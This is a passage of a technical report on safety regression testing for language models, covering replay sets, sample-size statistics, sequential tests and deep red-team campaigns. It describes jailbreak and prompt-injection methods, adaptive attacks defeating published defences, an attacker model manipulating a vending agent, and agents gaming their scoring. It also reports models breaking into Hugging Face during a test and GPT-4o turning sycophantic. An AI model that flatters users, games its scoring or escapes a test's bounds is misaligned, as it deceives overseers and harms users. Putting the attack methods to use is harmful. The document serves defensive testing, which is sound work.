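A replayed attack can also succeed for the first time by chance. Kaya compressed the three models in the study to 8 bits, a much milder compression than 4 bits. In the test with supplied opening words, the overall rate of harmful replies barely moved, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A developer replaying 100 attacks might therefore see several results change even though the system is no weaker overall.

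If a model change has no overall effect, about as many jailbreak prompts should start working as stop working. When Kaya compressed Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits, 13 of 400 prompts started working and 54 stopped working.

### Known attacks that become more effective

A change can also make a whole family of attacks succeed more often, as the last stage of training did for template attacks on Tulu 3.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar case in a much stronger model. Franco tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and its minor update, Fable 5.1, on the same 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. A persuasion attack, which rewrites each request once without seeing the target's reply, succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The success rate of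 the tree-search attack TAP rose from 5.0% to 8.8%.

Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 answering more often. It returned nothing to 24% of the attack prompts, compared with 44% for Fable 5. Among prompts that got an answer, TAP's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%, but persuasion's still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%.

Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which weakens the comparison. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would not make a target look safer, yet TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new attacker. Franco is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

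A replay set of previously successful attacks would be a poor way to find this regression. It would contain few persuasion prompts, because persuasion had worked on only 33 requests against Fable 5. The developer needs to write new prompts from each known attack family, including those that currently fail, and compare the success rates of the two versions.

A quick check can detect a regression if the change is large enough. At Franco's rates, one persuasion attempt at each of 1,000 requests would succeed about 4 times against Fable 5 and 76 times against Fable 5.1. Smaller changes are harder to detect. TAP on 200 requests would succeed about 10 times against Fable 5 and 17 or 18 times against Fable 5.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

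The requests also need to cover many kinds of harm. A check limited to child-safety requests and TAP would have shown Fable 5.1 to be an improvement. Timm and colleagues found similarly mixed results in two versions of Grok. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as biology. Using attacks assembled by experts, they found 10 that worked in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

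### New weaknesses

Stored attacks and known families help little when a change creates a problem nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved, but how the problem passed OpenAI's tests is relevant to red teaming.

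OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of those tests.

| Test before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reported problem | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | The testers worried about tone and didn't name sycophancy |
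| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements, such as thumbs-up ratings, were unsuited to detecting it |

OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' vague doubts and released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

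The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not reveal this interaction, so a developer also needs to test the combined version.

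OpenAI now includes sycophancy in its release tests, which should catch the same problem if it returns. Finding unfamiliar problems takes open-ended exploration, which a deep campaign can provide only if the testers look for more than jailbreaks. In this case, informal conversations were the only pre-release test that gave warning, and they cost far less than a campaign.

### How often changes cause regressions

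Nobody seems to have published data on how often changes to deployed AI systems cause safety regressions. Fuzzing research found that most reported software bugs came from recent changes, but that is different from how often changes introduce bugs.

Cao and colleagues found regressions in 84 of 138 fine-tuned versions, and Kadadekar found them in 7 of 11 compressed ones. These are the nearest figures for how often a change causes a regression, but both come from experiments on open models in which the researchers chose the data and methods. A company that mixes safety examples into its fine-tuning data might have far fewer regressions. No comparable figures exist for system prompts, filters or new tools. In the running example, one regression per 40 changes would mean one a month, while one per four changes would mean ten a month.

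*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models, especially within the same family. But an intermediate version can still regress, and comparing distant versions can hide this. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the security of code written by successive models. In three families, the gap between how often the code worked and how often it was secure widened in the middle version and narrowed again in the newest. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed the widening. It also appeared only with 50 samples per task, so testing with one sample per task would have missed it too.

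Counting regressions is also difficult because some apparent ones are false alarms. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with earlier models, most declines in safety scores were not statistically significant. A low score for hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. In a later document, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 Instant and its May and June updates on the same tests. It warned against comparing these results with scores in older documents, because its policies, datasets and judges change over time. Scoring each small update this way could eventually show how often regressions occur, if the developer also reruns the older versions whenever the tests change.

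## Designing the quick check

Replaying stored attacks catches old weaknesses that return. Catching a known type of attack that has become more effective takes new prompts and a comparison between versions. A quick check needs both, and a sensible order puts the cheapest steps first:

1. Grade the change by how likely it is to weaken the system.
2. Replay the stored attacks.
3. Run a small fresh sample of attacks that are strong for their cost.
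4. Compare the results with those of a reference version, an earlier version of the system that gets the same test.
5. Pass the change, block it, or escalate it to a longer test.

If a replayed attack clearly works again, the developer can block the change without paying for the fresh sample.

### Grading changes by risk

The grade should depend on which part of the system a change affects. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that updating the documents a product searches for answers can alter the product's behaviour, so those documents count as part of the system.

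In the running example, checks that average 12,500 calls use 500,000 calls a month. The table shows one way to divide those calls by risk, with a replay set of 240 attacks, each tried ten times.

| Risk | Typical changes | Test | Calls per change | Changes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Application code that leaves the model, prompt, filters and tools alone | Replay set only | 2,400 | 20 |
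| Medium | Edited system prompt, stricter filter | Replay set, then 600 requests with up to 8 attempts each, on two versions | 12,000 | 15 |
| High | New weights, compression, new tool, looser filter | Replay set, then 1,300 requests with up to 20 attempts each, on two versions | 54,400 | 5 |

Further training belongs in the high-risk group because it made Tulu 3 much easier to attack in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests. The medium grade for system prompts is more of a guess, since nobody has published comparable figures for them. The developer can skip any product that a change doesn't affect.

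A developer can test the grades by running the medium test on a random tenth of the low-risk changes. Here that means two extra fresh samples a month, at 9,600 calls each. If these samples reveal regressions, the grading is too lenient.

### Building and pruning the replay set

Most of the replay set comes from the developer's own campaigns, and published attacks can fill the gaps. Engineers often take weeks or months to add a newly published attack to a test system. Fang and colleagues automated this work and produced a runnable attack from a paper in 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, although larger differences in both directions could cancel out in that average. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes another way to renew the set. The method starts from a list of harmful goals and uses several development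 models to generate attack prompts and select which to keep.

Before storing an attack, the tester should run it about 20 times to estimate how often it works. An attack that succeeded once in a long campaign may have done so by luck, in which case it will usually do worse next time, even on the same version. A developer who compares the new version with the original discovery could mistake that drop for an improvement. Rerunning the attack on both versions avoids this problem.

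The quick check also needs to try each stored attack enough times to show whether it still works. Ten tries give a 97% chance of catching an attack that works 30% of the time, like a typical Best-of-N prompt, but only an 18% chance of catching one that works 2% of the time.

Near-copies waste calls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for prompts that come in families, such as rewordings of one template:

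effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 240 attacks come in families of ten, a ρ of 0.1 makes them worth about 126 independent attacks, and a ρ of 0.5 makes them worth only 44. Keeping two or three attacks from each family leaves room for new families at the same cost.

The set also accumulates attacks that no longer work. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four older attacks failed on every request in a 50-request test of GPT-5.6 Sol, while a newer attack still had some success. For two of the four, a safety filter blocked long prompts before they reached the model, so their failure gave no information about the model itself. If the provider loosened that filter, those attacks might work again. It is therefore safer to archive old attacks than to delete them,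 and to run the archive occasionally and after any change to a filter.

### Hiding part of the set

Developers often train a model on the attacks that broke it. If the quick check then uses the same attacks, the model may pass because it has learned those particular prompts, even though close variants still work. The people who train the model should therefore see only part of the replay set.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available filters, models that classify requests as harmful or harmless, and found a large gap of this kind. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts were worded as business or research requests, so they may have been harder as well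 as unfamiliar. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, though, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attacks secret partly to prevent this kind of overfitting. The safety benchmark it builds on has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one.

A developer with 240 stored attacks could give 160 to the training team and keep the other 80 hidden with a separate team that reports only totals. The hidden attacks should include rewordings of visible ones and a few families of attack that the training team has never seen. If the visible attacks fail but their rewordings succeed, the model has probably learned the wording of the visible attacks. The training team may need to see a hidden attack to fix the weakness it exposed. That attack then belongs with the visible ones,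 and a new hidden attack should replace it.

The MLCommons benchmark's designers also warn that a model may learn to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, even if the content is harmless. Putting a few dozen harmless requests into the same templates would reveal this.

### How many requests to test

The fresh sample tries attacks in order of past success. Its size depends on the smallest rise in attack success that the developer wants to detect. A standard formula for comparing two versions is

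n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of requests per version, p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ is the new one. The other two numbers set the chances of error. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that looks for changes in either direction (a two-sided test), z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, known as 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

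For a rise from 2% to 5%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 requests per version. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a method for regression-testing AI agents, uses a one-sided test that looks only for deterioration, which would need about 460. Smaller changes take far more requests:

| Rise in attack success | Requests per version, two-sided test |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 134 |
| 2% to 5% | 585 |
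| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |

Extra attempts at the same request don't count as extra requests, because their results are related. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so nobody can tell from these figures what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that about ten attempts per request is usually enough, and that the rest of the budget can go to more requests.

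#### When no attack succeeds

A quick check with no successes only sets an upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. After 300 tries with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries with no successes.

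Kaur points out that setting an upper bound on one version's harm rate is easier than comparing two versions. A run of 299 tries with no harmful responses is enough to set the bound at 1%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per version, even with a one-sided test. A test with 520 prompts, the size of a popular public collection, would detect that fall only 23% of the time.

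#### Testing the same requests on both versions

Testing the same requests on both versions usually reduces the number needed, because some requests are much harder than others and pairing the results removes that source of variation. Young used McNemar's test for comparisons like this. It ignores every request with the same result on both versions and calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of requests on which attacks started working and c is the number on which they stopped.

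Suppose attacks succeed on 12 of 600 requests with the old version and 22 with the new one, including 9 that succeed on both. Then 13 succeed only on the new version (b) and 3 only on the old one (c), which gives a test statistic of 6.25, above the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. Treating the two versions as separate samples gives about 3.0, so the developer would miss the regression.

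Pairing saves more requests when the old and new results overlap more. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 5% takes about 260 paired requests if every request that succeeded before still succeeds, and about 430 if half do. If the results are unrelated, pairing saves nothing. Many jailbreaks fail when resent, so the saving may be modest when each request gets only one attempt.

### False alarms

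If the developer tests each of the 40 monthly changes with a comparison that has a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect about two false alarms a month. In a two-sided test, about one of them will be an apparent improvement, which need not delay a release.

An overall rate can hide a serious regression in one category of harm, although checking each category separately increases the number of false alarms. Suppose 600 requests cover ten categories equally, and a change raises attack success in one category from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 3.8%, which the comparison would miss slightly more than half the time. In the affected category, successes would rise from about 1 in 60 to 12 in 60. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression tests to run, makes a similar case for judging groups of related tests, because a single failure may be random and the average over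 all tests is too coarse.

Ten separate tests on each of 40 changes would produce about 20 false alarms a month. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. With ten tests, the strongest result has to pass a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the next 0.56%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in one category with 80% power takes about 990 requests per version at the 0.5% threshold, compared with 585 at 5%. A small check can therefore detect only large changes within a category.

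A poor judge can make the comparison almost useless. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that judges searching for telltale phrases flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless responses. If 2% of attacks really succeed, only about 6% of the responses such a judge flags are real successes. If the true success rate rose from 2% to 5%, the share of responses flagged would rise only from 31.2% to 33.0%, and detecting that change would take about 10,600 requests per version.

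#### Pass, block or escalate

A test may find no significant difference only because it was too small. Bhardwaj therefore allows three verdicts. A change fails if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if there is no significant difference and the test had enough power to find one. Anything else is inconclusive. For instance, a test with 200 requests per version would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, so finding no significant difference would be inconclusive.

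An inconclusive quick check on a risky change is a good reason to run a longer test, and so is a first alarm, unless the failure is obvious. The longer test might use 2,000 new requests on each version, with up to eight attempts per request, for a maximum of 32,000 calls. It would almost certainly confirm a real rise from 2% to 5%. Each test has a 2.5% chance of falsely indicating deterioration, so both would do so on only one change in 1,600, or about once in three years.

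For a replayed attack, the longer test can use much less of the budget. If a second judge or a person agrees that the attack worked, the tester can run it another 50 times on both versions. The developer should block the change if the attack works clearly more often on the new version.

### Stopping early

A fixed-size test wastes calls once the result is clear. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough.

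Suppose the developer knows from thousands of earlier calls that the reference version's rate is 2% and wants to detect a rise to 5%. The tester keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 5% divided by their probability if it is 2%. It starts at 1. Each request that breaks multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each request that holds multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. The tester raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 32 and passes the change if it falls to 0.205. These limits give roughly a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

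Four successes in the first ten requests would trigger an alarm, and 51 requests without a success would produce a pass. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 120 requests on average if the rate is still 2% and about 150 if it has risen to 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 300. Bhardwaj reports a similar saving for an agent that should complete 90% of its tasks, with an average of 52 trials instead of 109 when the agent has not deteriorated.

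However, an early pass is weak evidence of a low success rate. After 51 requests with no successes, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. A developer who also wants to limit the absolute rate should set a minimum number of requests.

The tester must also choose the stopping rule in advance. If the tester checks an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that Wald's test also doesn't protect a team that stops whenever the results look favourable.

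Some newer methods use confidence sequences, which are ranges of plausible values that remain valid however often the tester checks the results. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) take this approach in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They also found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate selection methods, so a developer can reasonably start with random selection.

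*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares these methods to betting against the assumption that nothing is wrong. If that assumption is true, the game is fair and large winnings are unlikely. The running ratio above can serve as the bettor's money. Someone who starts with $1 has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching $40 if the true rate is 2% or lower. A tester who raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 40 can therefore check it after every request and stop at any time, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 2.5%.

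### Slow drift

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a series of small regressions. Suppose ten changes each raise the attack success rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 2% to 7%. With 585 requests per version, each comparison has only about a 5% to 8% chance of flagging the rise, and the chance that none of the ten flags it is roughly even. If one does, the longer test will probably fail to confirm it, because half a point is hard to detect even with 2,000 requests.

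The remedy is to also compare the current version with a fixed past release. Detecting the whole rise from 2% to 7% takes only about 270 requests per version. With 585 requests per version, the comparison has an 80% chance of raising an alarm after the sixth change, when the rate reaches 5%, and about a 99% chance after the tenth.

In the running example, ten changes take about a week. A weekly comparison with the fixed release, with up to eight attempts at each of 600 requests on both versions, would use at most 38,400 calls a month, less than 4% of the total budget.

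The comparison with the previous version still helps to identify the change that caused a sudden regression. Gradual drift has no single cause, so undoing the latest change would recover only half a point. The developer may have to return to the earlier release or strengthen the current version's defences.

The developer should keep the fixed release until deliberately choosing another, for example after a deep campaign. Replacing it with the current version every month would let the drift continue from a higher starting point. If the judge changes, the developer can run the new judge on the old release's stored responses without calling the target again.

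### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to quick checks is that fixed tests make a system look more robust than it is. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and broke all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

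The defences used four approaches: special prompts, training against known attacks, filters, and tests that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each approach and adjusted it to the defence. Their automated methods included a model trained by trial and error to write attacks, and a search that repeatedly altered promising prompts. They also held a competition with more than 500 people.

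Three of the defences relied on prompts. One of them, RPO, mainly targets jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against it at least 96% of the time. The other two mainly target prompt injection. Spotlighting marks which text is trustworthy, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Against these two, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The fixed test missed almost all of the weakness here, which is the problem with training and testing on known attacks.

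The most resistant filter, PIGuard, let through 71% of the adaptive attacks. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attacker could see the confidence scores of the filters it attacked. Their aim was to find out whether the defences could be broken, so the success rates don't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed or how much they would have to spend. But the results are strong evidence that a low success rate on fixed attacks is a poor measure of robustness.

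A quick check is still useful for detecting whether known weaknesses have returned, although a test of that size can miss some. A pass doesn't show that the system would withstand an attacker who adapts, even if every stored attack fails. Developers should report a pass only as evidence that known weaknesses have not returned, and base claims about robustness on tests in which attackers can respond to the defence.

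## Designing the deep campaign

To learn how well a system resists attackers who adapt, a developer has to search for weaknesses the way they do. This takes far more calls than a quick check allows, so a deep campaign should leave known attacks to the quick check and look for weaknesses that a small test cannot find.

The deep campaign mainly targets new families of attack. Universal jailbreaks also need a long test, because one success doesn't show that an attack works across a whole field of harmful requests. Timm and colleagues calculate that if an attack's true success rate is 85%, a tester needs 103 requests to confirm that it works on more than 75% of them. Confirming one attack therefore takes few calls, but confirming 1,500 candidates would take about 155,000.

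Long conversations and agent tasks use many calls per attempt. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message reveals it, and an agent may take dozens of steps before it reads a planted instruction. If each attempt takes 50 calls, a quick check of 12,500 calls allows 250 attempts, while a campaign of 2,000,000 calls allows 40,000.

Agent tests have to look at what the system does as well as what it writes. OpenAI set its attacker model GPT‑Red against an AI agent that manages a vending machine in the company's office. GPT‑Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

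Such tests need strong isolation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, on their own during a safety test in July 2026.

### Four ways to search

#### Trained attackers

OpenAI trained GPT‑Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models learn at the same time. GPT‑Red earned a reward for causing a real failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task, so they could not earn it by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

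On ten new data-theft scenarios, OpenAI found that GPT‑Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with instructions to attack, and used fewer tokens. Training such an attacker is expensive, so most developers will have to use a general-purpose model with good instructions.

A trained attacker finds fewer successful attacks once the developer has trained the target against it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT‑Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. At that rate, 2,000,000 single-call attempts would still produce about 1,000 successes, but they might all be of a few kinds. The low rate is good evidence that the target resists GPT‑Red, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker that uses different methods. The next campaign therefore needs a new attacker, or at least one that the target has never trained against.

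#### Agents that devise attacks

*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that write attack algorithms instead of attack prompts. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, began with the code and results of 33 published methods. It proposed a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result, repeating this cycle about 100 times in each run. The methods need access to the target's internals, which a developer has for its own model.

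The best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen requests against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI model that filters harmful text, compared with 48% for the best published method. An agent-written method succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model designed to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best published method after tuning. The agent had developed its method on three unrelated models.

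Each attack on the 70-billion-parameter model had a budget of 10^18 operations. At two operations per parameter per token, that equals about 7,000 calls of 1,000 tokens each. Fifty such attacks would use 350,000 calls, about a sixth of the campaign in the running example, not counting the work of developing the method.

Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning older methods, and new ideas were rare. When the agent started with only one published method, the lowest error it reached on the training task was about 18 times as large. A developer can therefore expect agents like these to improve known families of methods, but has less reason to expect them to discover a new one. Models have improved since the experiment, though, and *Claudini* presents its results as a lower bound.

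The agents also exploited the scoring. In one run, Claude began doing this after about 95 attempts, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. This improved its score on the training request but didn't help on unseen ones, which is a good reason to withhold some requests from the agent.

#### Experts

Human experts are slow, but they can notice a problem that nobody has defined yet, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the main choices in setting up such a team: who belongs to it and how much access and what guidance they get. Access greatly affects the cost. For example, an expert who can test the model without its filters can tell which layer stopped an attack instead of guessing.

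Comparisons of human and automated attackers have had mixed results. GPT‑Red did far better than people against GPT-5.1, but the human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' competition outdid the automated search. That competition pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, so its result is weak evidence of what a team of five would achieve.

#### Contests and bounties

A contest brings in varied attacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, takes its attacks from 19 public competitions and lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

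In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public contest to test filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in prizes. That seems cheap for the number of people involved, although it leaves out the staff time spent running the contest and reviewing entries.

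Contest participants choose where to look, so they can leave dull but important parts of a system untested. A bounty, which pays for valid reports at any time, has the same drawback but continues between campaigns.

A sensible order is to start with automated search across the whole system, then send experts to the areas where it partly succeeded or its judge is unreliable. A contest makes most sense later, after the developer has fixed the easy problems, so that it doesn't pay prizes for them.

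### How much depth strong safeguards demand

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but the effort required varied widely. In a test of one leading system's defences against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. Breaking the defences of a system released six months later took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

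This comparison covers only two systems, and the time needed depends on the attacker, but it shows how misleading a fixed time limit can be. A one-hour session would have easily broken the first system and made the second look secure.

Protection can be just as uneven within one system. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. So an expert who finds nothing in an hour has learned less about the protection against biological misuse than they would have about a less defended field. A developer that has concentrated its safeguards on one field should expect to spend many more hours per finding there, and should set aside some time for the others, where a few minutes may be enough to find a jailbreak.

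The institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. How much work a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more, so a developer can't assume that a more capable version needs less testing.

#### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, measures depth in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted how many met their 75% standard for a universal jailbreak in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

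| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise helped a great deal on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's attacks mostly did better where random ones already worked, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made it easier to exploit known weaknesses but didn't reveal new ones. However, the expert had to build every attack from the same 67 techniques, and so had little chance to find anything new.

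The average costs are the report's simplest estimates. A stricter estimate covers what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak, and it gives near-copies less weight than separate discoveries. This amount is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

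For the two models that resisted every attack, the price is a lower limit based on the 3/n rule for tests in which no attack succeeds. Under the report's formula, testing twice as many attacks without a success would double this limit, so it depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, as many as 300,000 of the others could still work.

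Timm and colleagues also fixed their attacks in advance. They left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which they consider more effective against strong models but too expensive for such a broad test. In Franco's tests, the adaptive tree-search attack TAP still succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude Fable 5. A developer with strong safeguards can reasonably start by recombining known techniques, but most of the campaign should go to adaptive searches.

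#### Screening first, confirming later

The leaderboard's testing procedure is a good model for that opening stage. Each attack was first tried on 8 requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tried on 24 new requests in that field, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72.

The first stage takes 60,000 calls per model, not counting follow-up messages, while running every attack on all 360 requests would take 540,000. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, and one with a true success rate of 25% has an 11% chance. By the report's estimates, screening cut the typical cost of finding a universal jailbreak from $925 to $164 on Grok 4.5 and from $3,300 to $393 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shorter screens of three to five requests were slightly cheaper still.

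The counts are probably too low, because the judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. A person should therefore review the attacks that narrowly fail a stage of a campaign.

#### Later results

Newer models show the same spread. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests in plain form and up to 99.4% under one fixed attack, so breaking it takes very little searching.

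Gray Swan reports that, in its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both also tested in November. These rates are low, but a campaign makes a great many attempts.

### When to run a campaign

A fixed schedule keeps deep campaigns from being repeatedly postponed. In the running example, checks of 12,500 calls leave enough budget for one deep campaign every four months. Regular campaigns also cover cases where the system has barely changed but attackers have improved, for instance because a stronger model has become available to write their attacks.

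Other events can justify bringing the date forward:

- **A major release.** Findings are most useful while the developer can still delay or change the product.
- **A large change.** A newly pretrained model, a new type of input or a tool that can spend money makes much of the last campaign out of date.
- **A newly published attack.** The developer can first try it on a few hundred requests, and search for variants only if it works.
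- **Signs of drift.** A clear rise in attack success since the fixed reference release suggests that small changes have added up.

An early campaign should normally replace the next scheduled one, since the budget pays for only three a year. However, a serious new attack may justify an extra, smaller campaign aimed at that attack alone.

Timing is hardest before a release. Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model. Testers can start on an earlier candidate, then rerun the successful attacks on the final version and reserve perhaps a tenth of the calls for new searches. Chang and colleagues found that attacks usually carry over well between versions from the same pretraining run, so most of the early work remains useful.

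Developers that publish their models' weights cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and as Struppek and colleagues note, even unskilled users can apply a shared attack to one request after another. These developers should run almost the whole campaign before release.

#### What laws and company policies require

The law leaves most of these decisions to developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how many attempts to make or how often to test. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in that report, and they set out in their own safety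 frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, dealt with gradual change more directly. It called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The rule concerned dangerous abilities, not jailbreaks, but the same idea suits a campaign. Without some limit on accumulated change, a developer could make 160 small changes without any one being large enough to trigger a test.

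### When to stop

Discoveries become rarer as a campaign goes on, but they also come in bursts, so a quiet spell is a poor reason to stop. Good-Turing estimation is a better guide. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, and ecologists now use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see.

The tester sorts the successful attacks into kinds and counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Then

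chance that the next attempt finds a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of attempts so far.

This is because, if all the attempts were shuffled, the last one would be a new discovery only if no other attempt had found the same kind. The chance of that is f₁/n, the share of attempts that found a kind no other attempt found.

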